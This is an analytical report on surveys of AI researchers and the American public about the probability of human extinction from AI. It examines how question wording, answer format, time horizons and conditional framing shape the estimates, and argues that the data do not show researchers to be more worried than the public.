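O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives in media and policy. It is good evidence that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction from AI. But O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, and the answers do not establish this. A person's greatest worry is a poor guide to what else they expect, and half of the same researchers thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable.

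The question let respondents name only one worry. If all 3,718 had been like Marta, who put the chance of extinction at 10% but worried more about faked videos, none would have mentioned extinction. The result would have been the same if they had all put the chance at zero.

People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction and still give it a low priority, as polling of voters shows directly. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. In that poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue, which is more than nine in ten of those who called it likely.

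Researchers could do the same as voters. Many optimists in ESPAI still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, but they might well have named something else if asked for their greatest worry.

The 3% figure is evidence that most researchers don't think extinction is more likely than not within their lifetimes, since it would be very odd for so few of them to mention it if they did. But we can't tell from a low rate of mentions whether researchers put the chance at one in ten or one in a million, and the reversal claim depends on differences of that size.

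### Why 73% does not mean the public expects extinction

Concern depends on both how likely someone thinks an outcome is and how bad it would be. A homeowner can be very concerned about fire while being almost sure that her house will never burn down. Human extinction would be so bad that even a tiny probability could justify the answer "very concerned", so the Quinnipiac poll doesn't show that three-quarters of Americans think AI will probably end humanity.

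The answers change a great deal when pollsters ask about likelihood. Jain's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% come from the same year. The surveys used different samples and took place almost four months apart, with the September news in between, but only an extraordinary change of opinion could account for the whole difference. Even a respondent who chose "almost certain" in the Politico poll may have meant only that AI could destroy humanity, as nuclear weapons could, not that it would.

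Some of the concern may also be about people misusing AI. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but such harm could fall far short of extinction.

The 73% does show that most Americans no longer dismiss the danger when they hear it described. It can't show that they are more alarmed than researchers, because O'Donovan and colleagues never asked researchers the same question. Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with the London survey's 3.4% would make the public look more than twenty times as worried as researchers. Comparing the 4% of Americans who picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction with the 12% upper bound for the London codes would instead make researchers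 look three times as worried as the public.

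## The probabilities of extinction that researchers and the public state

In ESPAI, the typical AI researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something as bad, at 5%. When two separate polls asked Americans for a number, their median answer was higher. People who make the reversal claim often have the 5% figure in mind. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, ESPAI led to a run of headlines one January about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That is an alarming estimate for a profession to give about its own work, but it supports the reversal claim only if the public's estimate is lower.

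### How AI Impacts asked the researchers

Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 round of ESPAI in October. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), emailed everyone whose address they could find, and offered $50 for taking part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. 2,778 researchers responded, 15% of those the team reached.

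To cover many topics without exhausting respondents, the team gave most questions to a random subset of them, but almost everyone received two questions that mentioned extinction. One asked about the long-run effects of HLMI. The other had three versions, and each respondent saw one at random. The three groups should therefore have held similar views, so a large difference in their answers would suggest that the wording affected them.

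All three versions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or the period:

- The general version named "future AI advances" as the cause and set no time limit. The median answer was 5%.
- The control version named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again with no time limit. The median answer was 10%.
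- The 100-year version repeated the general version but added "within the next 100 years". The median answer was 5%.

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because loss of control is only one way those advances could lead to extinction (terrorists with an AI-designed virus would be another). But the control version's doubled median exaggerates the inconsistency. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 47% of those who saw the general version gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who saw the control version. That four-point difference was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. But the control version also had the higher mean in both 2022 and 2023, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

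For the question about HLMI, respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%. The mean was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the other three wordings, perhaps because dividing up 100% made people weigh disaster against four alternatives.

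None of these questions is about extinction alone. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in the FAQ that it isn't clear how much of the stated probability is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment or other terrible outcomes. She sees some evidence that extinction's share is low, since some respondents commented on other dangers. The answers therefore don't fully support headlines about AI wiping out humanity.

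### A divided profession

Researchers' estimates vary widely around the median of 5%. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. One in ten gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI language models the general version of the question and found that the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

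Most of the researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance were still optimistic about AI overall. Of all respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. That group made up about 33% of all respondents, more than half of the 58% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least that chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

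ESPAI also shows that researchers can state substantial probabilities of catastrophe while ranking other dangers above it. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly ranked seventh. The London survey could not test for this pattern because it asked only for the greatest worry.

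The survey offers a little evidence on Graham's suggestion that understanding AI makes people worry more. AI Impacts compared respondents by how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Thinking about the subject may raise people's estimates slightly, but people who are already worried also have more reason to think about it.

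### Stable answers, now three years old

On the HLMI question, researchers' median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of researchers giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. These drops alone don't show that researchers had grown calmer, because the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both years show no similar fall. The mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% for the general version and from 20.5% to 19.4% for the control version.

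Not all surveys of researchers have found the same median. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which 524 authors from two of the same conferences gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%. They also cite a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, in which 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The 36% is the share who agreed with that statement, so it can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

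The ESPAI medians are surprisingly steady, given that researchers came to expect HLMI 13 years sooner. In 2022 they gave it a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060, and in 2023 by 2047. The typical estimate of extinction did not rise, so the typical researcher does not seem to have thought that faster progress made disaster more likely.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but appears not to have published the results. Grace wrote on 31 October 2025 that they were "coming soon", and in November 2026 Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the benchmark for researchers. The largest set of researcher estimates therefore predates the AI advances of 2024 to 2026. The median's earlier stability is some reason to think it might still be near 5%, but researchers in 2023 had not seen the systems that led even heads of AI companies to call for a slowdown in 2026.

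### What Americans say when asked for a number

Most polls of the public do not collect numerical probabilities. One exception is a Rethink Priorities poll from 2 and 3 June 2023, reported in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023). The organisation asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and statistically adjusted the results to represent the adult population. It estimated a median answer of 15% and a mean of 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would say there was no chance.

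The same poll showed respondents a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Anyone who read it before giving a probability might have given a higher one as a result, because the statement describes extinction as a serious possibility and compares it with pandemics and nuclear war.

Respondents seemed much less worried when Rethink Priorities asked for answers in words rather than numbers in April 2023. It estimated that 66% of American adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely" within 10 years, and 46% thought so for 50 years. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Roughly a third therefore thought extinction within 50 years "only slightly likely", and the median respondent was near the bottom of that group.

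These answers are compatible with a median of 15%. Someone who calls extinction slightly likely might well give 15% when asked for a number, and the June question also covered a longer period. But a newspaper could cite the same organisation to report either that the typical American thinks extinction from AI is barely likely or that they put the probability at about one in seven.

To check whether people were hiding their fears, Rethink Priorities also asked respondents to guess what share of the population thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people report an embarrassing opinion more freely when they attribute it to others. The median guess was 13% and the mean was 18%, while 9% of respondents held the view themselves. Some respondents may have understated their own concern or overestimated other people's.

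A slightly newer figure comes from AI Impacts, the organisation behind ESPAI. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in all. Respondents estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, was to cause people "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". The median was 11% and the mean 24%. Grace and her co-author Nathan Young call the exercise small and scrappy, so its exact figures deserve little weight. But the wording is much closer to ESPAI's than Rethink Priorities' was, and the median is still above 5%.

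The polls also tested whether hearing arguments about the danger makes people more worried, as Mowshowitz supposed. Grace and Young asked respondents for a probability, showed them one argument, and asked again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it, for an average increase of about 1.3 percentage points. One argument was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and overall its results were similar to those of the real arguments. These results give Mowshowitz little support, though reading a single argument is very different from understanding AI.

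An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising people's estimates. One reader suggested that respondents may have moved towards the experts' extinction probability of around 5%, which was mentioned in the argument. Anyone who started at 11% would then have lowered their estimate.

More recent polls have gone back to describing probabilities in words instead of numbers. In Jain's 2026 poll, 27% of American voters said AI was likely to cause extinction, but the results do not show whether "likely" meant 30% or 90%, or what probability the other voters had in mind.

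### The estimates side by side

| Respondents | Outcome | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, ESPAI 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, ESPAI 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI researchers, ESPAI 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
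| AI researchers, ESPAI 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| US public, Rethink Priorities 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2,407 | 15% | 26% |
| US public, AI Impacts 2024 | Extinction or substantial disempowerment, if very advanced AI exists | About 570 | 11% | 24% |

Taken at face value, the table shows no reversal. Both public medians are higher than every researcher median, and both public means are higher than every researcher mean.

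The 100-year version of the ESPAI question and the Rethink Priorities poll, conducted four months apart, are the closest match in dates and time limits. The public's median was three times the researchers', even though the differences between the two questions should have raised the researchers' answers. Their question included disempowerment as well as extinction, and it covered about 23 more years.

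The groups are closer than "three times" suggests. About half of the public gave 15% or more. Among researchers who saw the 100-year version, 41% gave at least 10%, so at most 41% gave 15% or more, a gap of at least about nine percentage points. Many researchers still gave higher estimates than many members of the public. Elsey and Moss made a similar comparison in 2023, using a researcher median of around 5–10%, and concluded that the public's estimates were not obviously far out of step with those of people concerned about AI risk.

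### How one poll can give 1%, 15% and 26%

The public's most common answer is 1% and the researchers' median is 5%, but this does not show that researchers are five times as worried, so it does not support the reversal claim. The most common answer and the median can be far apart even within a single group.

Suppose ten people put the probability of extinction at 1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 90%. The most common answer is 1%, the median is 15% (halfway between the two middle answers), and the mean is just under 26%. These three figures are almost exactly what Rethink Priorities found.

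The most common answer is so low because people who think extinction very unlikely tend to choose the same small number, while everyone else's answers are spread over a wide range. In the example, seven of the ten people gave a figure above 1%. The most common answer is a good guide to what number people give when they think extinction very unlikely, but not to how many people think so.

The median doesn't have to be an answer anyone gave, and nobody in the example said 15%. A few people account for most of the mean, since the three highest answers in the example make up nearly three-quarters of the total. High answers also raise the mean among researchers, whose mean for the general version is more than three times their median. The mean of 16.2% therefore reflects very high figures from a minority of researchers, rather than a typical expectation of a one-in-six chance of disaster.

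The reversal claim is about researchers and the public as groups, so the medians are the fairest basis for comparison. The means are a useful check because they are more affected by the most worried members of each group. Here the medians and means point in the same direction. Elsey and Moss advise showing the whole distribution of answers instead of a single average, which would also make the overlap between the groups easier to see.

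### How far to trust the public's numbers

In a June 2023 poll, half of American adults put the chance of human extinction from AI by the end of the century at 15% or more. It is hard to believe that so many really expected this. In the same poll, 68% said they worried at most a little, in daily life, about AI's possible negative effects on themselves or society. Low everyday worry doesn't rule out a high estimate, but Elsey and Moss caution that respondents who answer with a probability may not fully grasp what likelihood their number implies. They also expected the answers to be very sensitive to how pollsters ask the question.

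Grace and colleagues don't treat the researchers' answers as reliable forecasts either. They point out that AI researchers are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that the answers vary too widely for most of them to be close to the truth. Grace defends the survey because it shows that some people who work in AI are worried about an existential disaster, however inaccurate their individual estimates may be. People have often assumed that nobody in the field is worried, which would be a strong reason for reassurance if it were true.

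That finding is real, but it concerns only researchers and would hold whether the public were more, less or equally worried. The public's higher estimates remove the usual support for the reversal claim, but they are too unreliable to establish the opposite. The XPT's public survey, for example, found a median of only about 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, whereas Rethink Priorities had found 15% for the same outcome and date.

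## How question wording and answer format change the estimates

In the XPT's public survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the same people answered the question again in a different format. No news about AI could explain a drop of that size. So before concluding from the public's 15% and the researchers' 5% that the public is more alarmed, we need to know how much of each number comes from how the question was asked, and whether a different format would affect both groups equally.

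### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific and asked them for percentages. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then stated the chance of each disaster as "1 in X", choosing X themselves.

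| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

People who cite this experiment usually mention a drop from 5% of about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That drop was in estimates of extinction from all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics, but the drop for AI alone was almost as large.

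The median estimate for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the percentage format and half of it in the odds format. Respondents seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compared with other threats, but almost no fixed idea of how large any threat was. This makes the reversal claim harder to test, because the claim depends on the size of each group's estimate.

The institute's research director discusses the result in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Karger thinks that people who state a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because they have little everyday experience of very rare events. The answer format may add to this confusion. Someone answering in whole percentages can express a tiny chance only as 0% or 1%, whereas someone filling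 in "1 in X" can make the chance ten times smaller by typing another zero.

Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as an example of a clever person using a percentage loosely. In his paraphrase, a New York Times journalist asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and she replied that she had to be an optimist, then said "maybe like 15%". Rethink Priorities found the same median answer among American adults. If an optimist can say 15%, some Americans who gave similar answers may also have meant that extinction was unlikely.

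But people may not really believe the odds are 1 in 30 million. The follow-up survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change lowered the answers. The institute later removed the rarest events from the list and asked again, and several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger could not tell whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or just wanted to say that the risk was very low. Either way, their answers depended on which rare events the institute included.

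The odds answers may also be much too low. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a chance of roughly 1 in 13,000 of dying out between 2022 and 2100. At 1 in 15 million, humans would be more than a thousand times safer than that, even with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so they should be safer from natural disasters, but defending a figure that low for all causes together would require great confidence.

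Reference points can sometimes improve a guess. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer, for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. But Rodriguez could reason that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and her answer can be checked against death records, while no comparable records exist for extinction by AI.

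### Whether the researchers' 5% would also fall

ESPAI asked researchers for probabilities in the ordinary way, so their 5% could also be a loose way of saying "very unlikely". In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace argues against this. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, she says, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. She suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions, but correcting them would not change the median.

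This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation, but rounding does not seem to explain the public's answers either. The XPT's public sample gave a median probability of 5% for extinction from all causes, so at most half can have answered below that. In the follow-up, at least half answered 1 in 15 million or less. If much the same people answered both times, either practically everyone who first answered below 5% dropped to 1 in 15 million or less, or some people who first answered 5% or more did so too. The second seems much more likely, and it is the kind of change Grace finds hard to imagine researchers making.

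The researchers' higher answers are harder to dismiss. On the general version of the extinction question, 47% of them put the probability at 10% or more. Grace says it would be strange if answers such as 10% and 50% were also confused attempts to enter a tiny number. It would be just as strange if many researchers sincerely meant more than 10% but hardly any meant about 5%.

If a sceptic counts every answer below 10% as zero, the median drops from 5% to zero, because 53% of the answers were below 10%. But the mean drops only from 16.2% to about 11% at the lowest, and a large minority of researchers still appears seriously worried, since nearly half of the respondents gave disaster at least a 10% chance.

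Grace also notes that, as far as she knows, only one study has observed the effect, and that the odds answers might be no more reliable than the percentages. Some respondents chose whatever probability was lowest on the list, which supports her doubt about reliability. The lack of other studies showing the effect is weaker evidence, because hardly anyone has looked for it. Karger calls the shortage of research on how to ask about rare events "a gaping hole".

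She also argues that if reflection led people to the lower answers, those who had thought more about AI would give lower estimates, and in ESPAI they did not. But a researcher can think about AI for years without comparing its risks with the risk from lightning.

Asking AI researchers for odds would be the direct way to settle the matter. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tried this with experts or superforecasters. He also described an experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on how to ask about unlikely events when researchers can check the answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produced more accurate forecasts than others. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers events up to July 2025, still lists methods for improving low-probability forecasts as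 future work.

The effect may be smaller among researchers, because they use probabilities at work and some already have a considered view of the danger. In the institute's follow-up, the public sample was also much worse at forecasting than the tournament's experts and superforecasters, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant on 38 questions with known outcomes. That is equivalent to the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

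However, people who forecast short-term questions accurately may still give different answers when the format changes. The tournament's experts also spent months on their forecasts, whereas ESPAI respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey. AI Impacts found in earlier rounds that framing affected researchers' answers, so it asks several versions of some questions.

Even a modest difference in how the two groups react to the odds format could reverse the comparison between them. If the format divided the public's 15% by 600,000, as it did for the AI question in the XPT's public survey, the result would be 1 in 4 million. The researchers' 5% would have to shrink 200,000-fold to match it. If it shrank only a thousandfold, to 1 in 20,000, researchers would appear 200 times as alarmed as the public.

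In that case the reversal claim would be true of the odds answers and false of the percentages, but the researchers' estimate would also be far lower than the 5% that made the claim popular. The percentages from the two groups are still worth comparing because both groups answered in the same format, but they can't show which group would give the higher answer in a different format.

### What counts as the disaster

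Suppose that by 2150 machines run every government, army and company, and people live comfortably but can never take back control. Under the ESPAI wording, this future could count as fully as human extinction, because humanity has been permanently and severely disempowered. Someone answering the Rethink Priorities question about extinction should not count it.

The wider wording should raise the researchers' answers, but ESPAI's results can't show by how much. Grace says AI Impacts chose the wider outcome because it was interested in any future that effectively ended humanity, even if some people survived. She also warns that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. A reader who sees only "extinction" in a headline may therefore picture a different kind of danger from the one researchers had in mind.

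Respondents don't reliably give lower probabilities to narrower outcomes. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment partly to find out how much of the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes was for disasters that severe, and how much was for milder ones. The narrower outcome should have received a lower probability, but all three versions of the question had a higher mean than the "extremely bad" question and a median at least as high.

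Among Americans, the AI Impacts poll, which included disempowerment, had a lower median estimate than the Rethink Priorities poll, which covered only extinction. The two polls differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that mentioning disempowerment lowers people's estimates. These answers also don't show how much of the researchers' 5% reflects disempowerment, so it would be unwise to subtract a share for it.

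Some researchers objected that ESPAI described the disaster too vaguely. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation" about extinction without saying how it would happen. The scenarios also left unclear what the AI would be able to do and when. He thinks such vague ideas distract people from more ordinary but more urgent problems.

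Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Grace answers a similar worry in the FAQ, noting that half of the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. This should have made respondents less likely to think only about extinction, but it doesn't make the extinction questions more specific.

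Grace told Scientific American that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. That is a good reason to ask about extinction, but it doesn't resolve van Erven's complaint about vagueness. AI Impacts did try to limit misunderstandings by having trial respondents explain aloud what they thought the questions meant. Two researchers could still both write 5% while imagining different outcomes, such as an engineered virus in 2035 and a machine government in 2300.

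A more specific question might not have produced lower estimates, though. The ESPAI version about human inability to control AI comes closest to naming a mechanism, and researchers gave it higher probabilities than they gave the general version. If AI Impacts had described a particular route to disaster in detail, as van Erven's criticism seems to require, the description might have made extinction easier to imagine and raised the estimates further.

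Vagueness alone can't explain why the public's estimates were higher than the researchers', because Rethink Priorities did not specify a mechanism either. It could still contribute if the groups fill in the missing details differently. A researcher might think of software that pursues the wrong goal, while a member of the public might think of killer robots from a film.

### Words in place of numbers

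When a poll offers phrases instead of asking for a number, "somewhat likely" can't be treated as a probability above 50%. In the second YouGov poll of 2023, 70% of Americans said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end the human race, and 62% said the same about an act of God. These shares add up to 132%, so at least 32% of respondents must have given that answer for both. If they had meant more than 50% each time, their probabilities for the two causes would add up to over 100%, even though the human race can end only once.

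Choosing a lower cut-off wouldn't solve the problem, because the same phrase can mean different things to different people, or to one person in different situations. Someone might call a 30% chance of rain unlikely but a 5% chance of dying in an operation quite likely. So the 44% of respondents in the same poll who called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely may have had different probabilities in mind, and some may not have been thinking of a probability at all.

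Governments have had the same problem. In 1961, American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. David Gray, the general responsible for the phrase, meant that the odds were about three to one against. The invasion failed, and according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Gray believed that his imprecise language had contributed to the blunder, which numbers might have prevented.

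"Very concerned" is even harder to convert into a probability, because concern also reflects how bad a person thinks an outcome would be. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1% could answer "very concerned" and "not concerned at all."

Asking for numbers avoids some of this ambiguity, but the XPT's public survey shows that people can also use percentages loosely. Percentages let researchers and the public answer on the same scale, so anyone can check how much a change of format affects the answers. That check isn't possible when one group has stated a probability and the other has only said how concerned it is.

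### When a probability becomes a share of people

Decrypt, a news site that covers cryptocurrency and AI, misreported the researchers' median probability of 5% as the share of researchers, and compared it with the 61% of Americans who see AI as a threat. This made the public look about twelve times as alarmed as the researchers.

A median of 5% means that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, as Scientific American correctly reported. If 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5%, their median is 5% and all of them see some danger. If instead five are certain of extinction and the other 95 rule it out, only 5% see any danger, which fits Decrypt's description, but the median is zero.

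Decrypt could have made a fairer comparison by counting the researchers whose probability met some minimum. The poll question doesn't specify how likely a disaster must be for AI to count as a threat, so the result would depend heavily on the minimum chosen. With a minimum of 10%, the share of researchers is between 38% and 51%, depending on the ESPAI question. With a minimum of 5%, it is 58% for extremely bad outcomes, almost the same as the 61% of Americans in the poll. If any chance above zero counts as a threat, the researchers' share could well be higher than the public's.

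## Time horizons, conditions and survey dates

The surveys of researchers and the public cover different periods, ask respondents to assume different things, and took place in different years. Any of these differences could create or hide a gap between the groups. For example, two people who agree completely about AI will give different probabilities of catastrophe if one answers for the next ten years and the other for the next hundred.

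### Converting between periods

The simplest way to compare probabilities over different periods is to assume a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of disaster is the same every year. If p is the chance of disaster over T years, the chance of getting through all T years safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through S years is (1 − p)^(S/T). The chance of disaster over S years is therefore:

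1 − (1 − p)^(S/T)

For small probabilities, the formula gives about twice the risk over twice the period. Simple doubling doesn't work for large probabilities because the result can exceed 100%. It would turn a 60% chance over 50 years into 120% over 100 years, while the formula gives 84%.

In 2023, 77 years before 2100, Rethink Priorities found that the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 15%. Assuming a constant annual risk, that is equivalent to 1 − 0.85^(100/77), or about 19%, over 100 years. The AI researchers surveyed by ESPAI gave a median of 5% for the next 100 years, which is equivalent to 1 − 0.95^(77/100), or about 3.9%, by 2100.

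| Period, starting in 2023 | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| To 2100 (77 years) | 15% (as stated) | 3.9% |
| 100 years | 19% | 5% (as stated) |

Over equal periods, the public's median is nearly four times the researchers' rather than three times, so correcting for the difference in time periods slightly widens the gap.

The formula works for medians because it keeps everyone's answers in the same order, so the middle answer stays in the middle. It doesn't work for means. Suppose one person gives 0% for the next century and another gives 50%. Converting each answer to 50 years and then averaging gives 14.6%, but converting their mean of 25% gives 13.4%. Converting the public's mean of 26% therefore requires the individual answers.

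### Why a constant hazard fits AI badly

A constant hazard is reasonable for asteroids, which are about as likely to hit the Earth in one century as in the next, but the danger from AI probably depends on when very capable systems arrive. An engineer might expect HLMI in 2050, give it a 15% chance of killing everyone in the following twenty years, and believe that humanity will be safe if it survives that period. Her probability of extinction from AI would be zero for the next ten years and 15% both by 2100 and over 100 years. From her 15% by 2100, the formula would wrongly give 2% for the next ten years and 19% over 100 years.

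ESPAI's results don't fit a constant hazard either. Any constant yearly risk adds up to near certainty over a long enough period, so researchers who assumed one should have answered almost 100% when the question had no time limit. Instead, the median answer was the same as for 100 years, and the means Grace and colleagues report are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the researchers expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century. They may also have paid little attention to the period, since each saw only one version of the question.

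The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the AI experts in the XPT gave a median probability of extinction caused by AI of 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. If the yearly risk were constant, 3% by 2100 would imply 1.1% by 2050, which matches the experts' median, but 0.3% by 2030, which is about fifteen times their median. The superforecasters gave 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100, and the same calculation produces a 2030 figure nearly 400 times theirs. The ten-year row in the table above is therefore the least reliable, and it would be wrong to report that the typical American expects a 2% chance of extinction within a decade.

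The two surveys can be compared without the formula, though. A consistent researcher who gives 5% for 100 years can't give more than 5% for the shorter period to 2100, whether she expects the danger early, late or evenly spread. So the difference in time limits can't explain why these two surveys don't support the reversal claim.

### Questions that assume powerful AI will exist

For ESPAI's question about extremely bad outcomes, researchers were told to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. Their answers are therefore estimates of the chance of disaster if HLMI arrives. The overall chance of disaster from AI is that figure multiplied by the chance that HLMI arrives, plus the chance that HLMI never arrives and AI still causes disaster.

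Suppose two researchers both answer 5% when a survey asks for the chance of extremely bad outcomes if HLMI exists, and both put the risk from lesser AI at 1% if it doesn't. If one of them thinks there is an 80% chance that HLMI will exist, her overall probability is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1%, or 4.2%. If the other thinks there is only a 20% chance, the same calculation gives 1.8%.

For researchers as a group, the first case is probably closer. In spring 2026, the median expert in LEAP gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute's definition covered only non-physical work, so it was less demanding than HLMI. If HLMI were also 80% likely, removing the condition would lower the researchers' 5% by only about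 one percentage point. Respondents to ESPAI's direct questions about extinction or disempowerment were not told to assume HLMI, and their median answers were no lower.

The question in the informal AI Impacts poll of Americans in 2024 was also conditional, so the closest researcher question is the one about HLMI. With both questions conditional, the public's median was again higher, at 11% compared with the researchers' 5%.

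The XPT offers some evidence of how much a condition changes people's answers. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked forecasters how likely extinction from any cause was by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence had arisen by 2070. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2% for extinction caused by AI in the tournament itself. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with 0.225%. But in the tournament, superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1% without assuming anything about AI, so the condition may have made little difference to them.

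The experts' answers also suggest that they expected the greatest danger soon after such systems arrived. When the organisers moved the date from 2100 to 2200, the experts' median rose from 6% to 7%. A constant annual risk would have raised it to about 13%.

Some survey questions raise the stated risk by asking people to assume that nobody intervenes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. They asked for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI development, and the median answer after the event was 70%. Someone could give that answer and still think disaster unlikely because they expected governments to step in. The respondents had also chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so their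 median can't be treated as an estimate of the public's.

### The American public in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe put a question much like ESPAI's to 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and published the results in January 2019. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report, gives the condition as "Suppose that high-level machine intelligence could be developed one day". Respondents then rated how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be. According to the report's *Executive summary*, 12% chose "extremely bad", with possible human extinction as the example, 22% "on balance bad", 21% "on balance good" and 5% "extremely good".

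The chapter compares these answers with those of the researchers in the 2016 round of ESPAI, who gave extremely bad outcomes an average probability of 9%. The public's 12% is a share of people, not a probability, so the two figures don't show that the public was slightly more alarmed.

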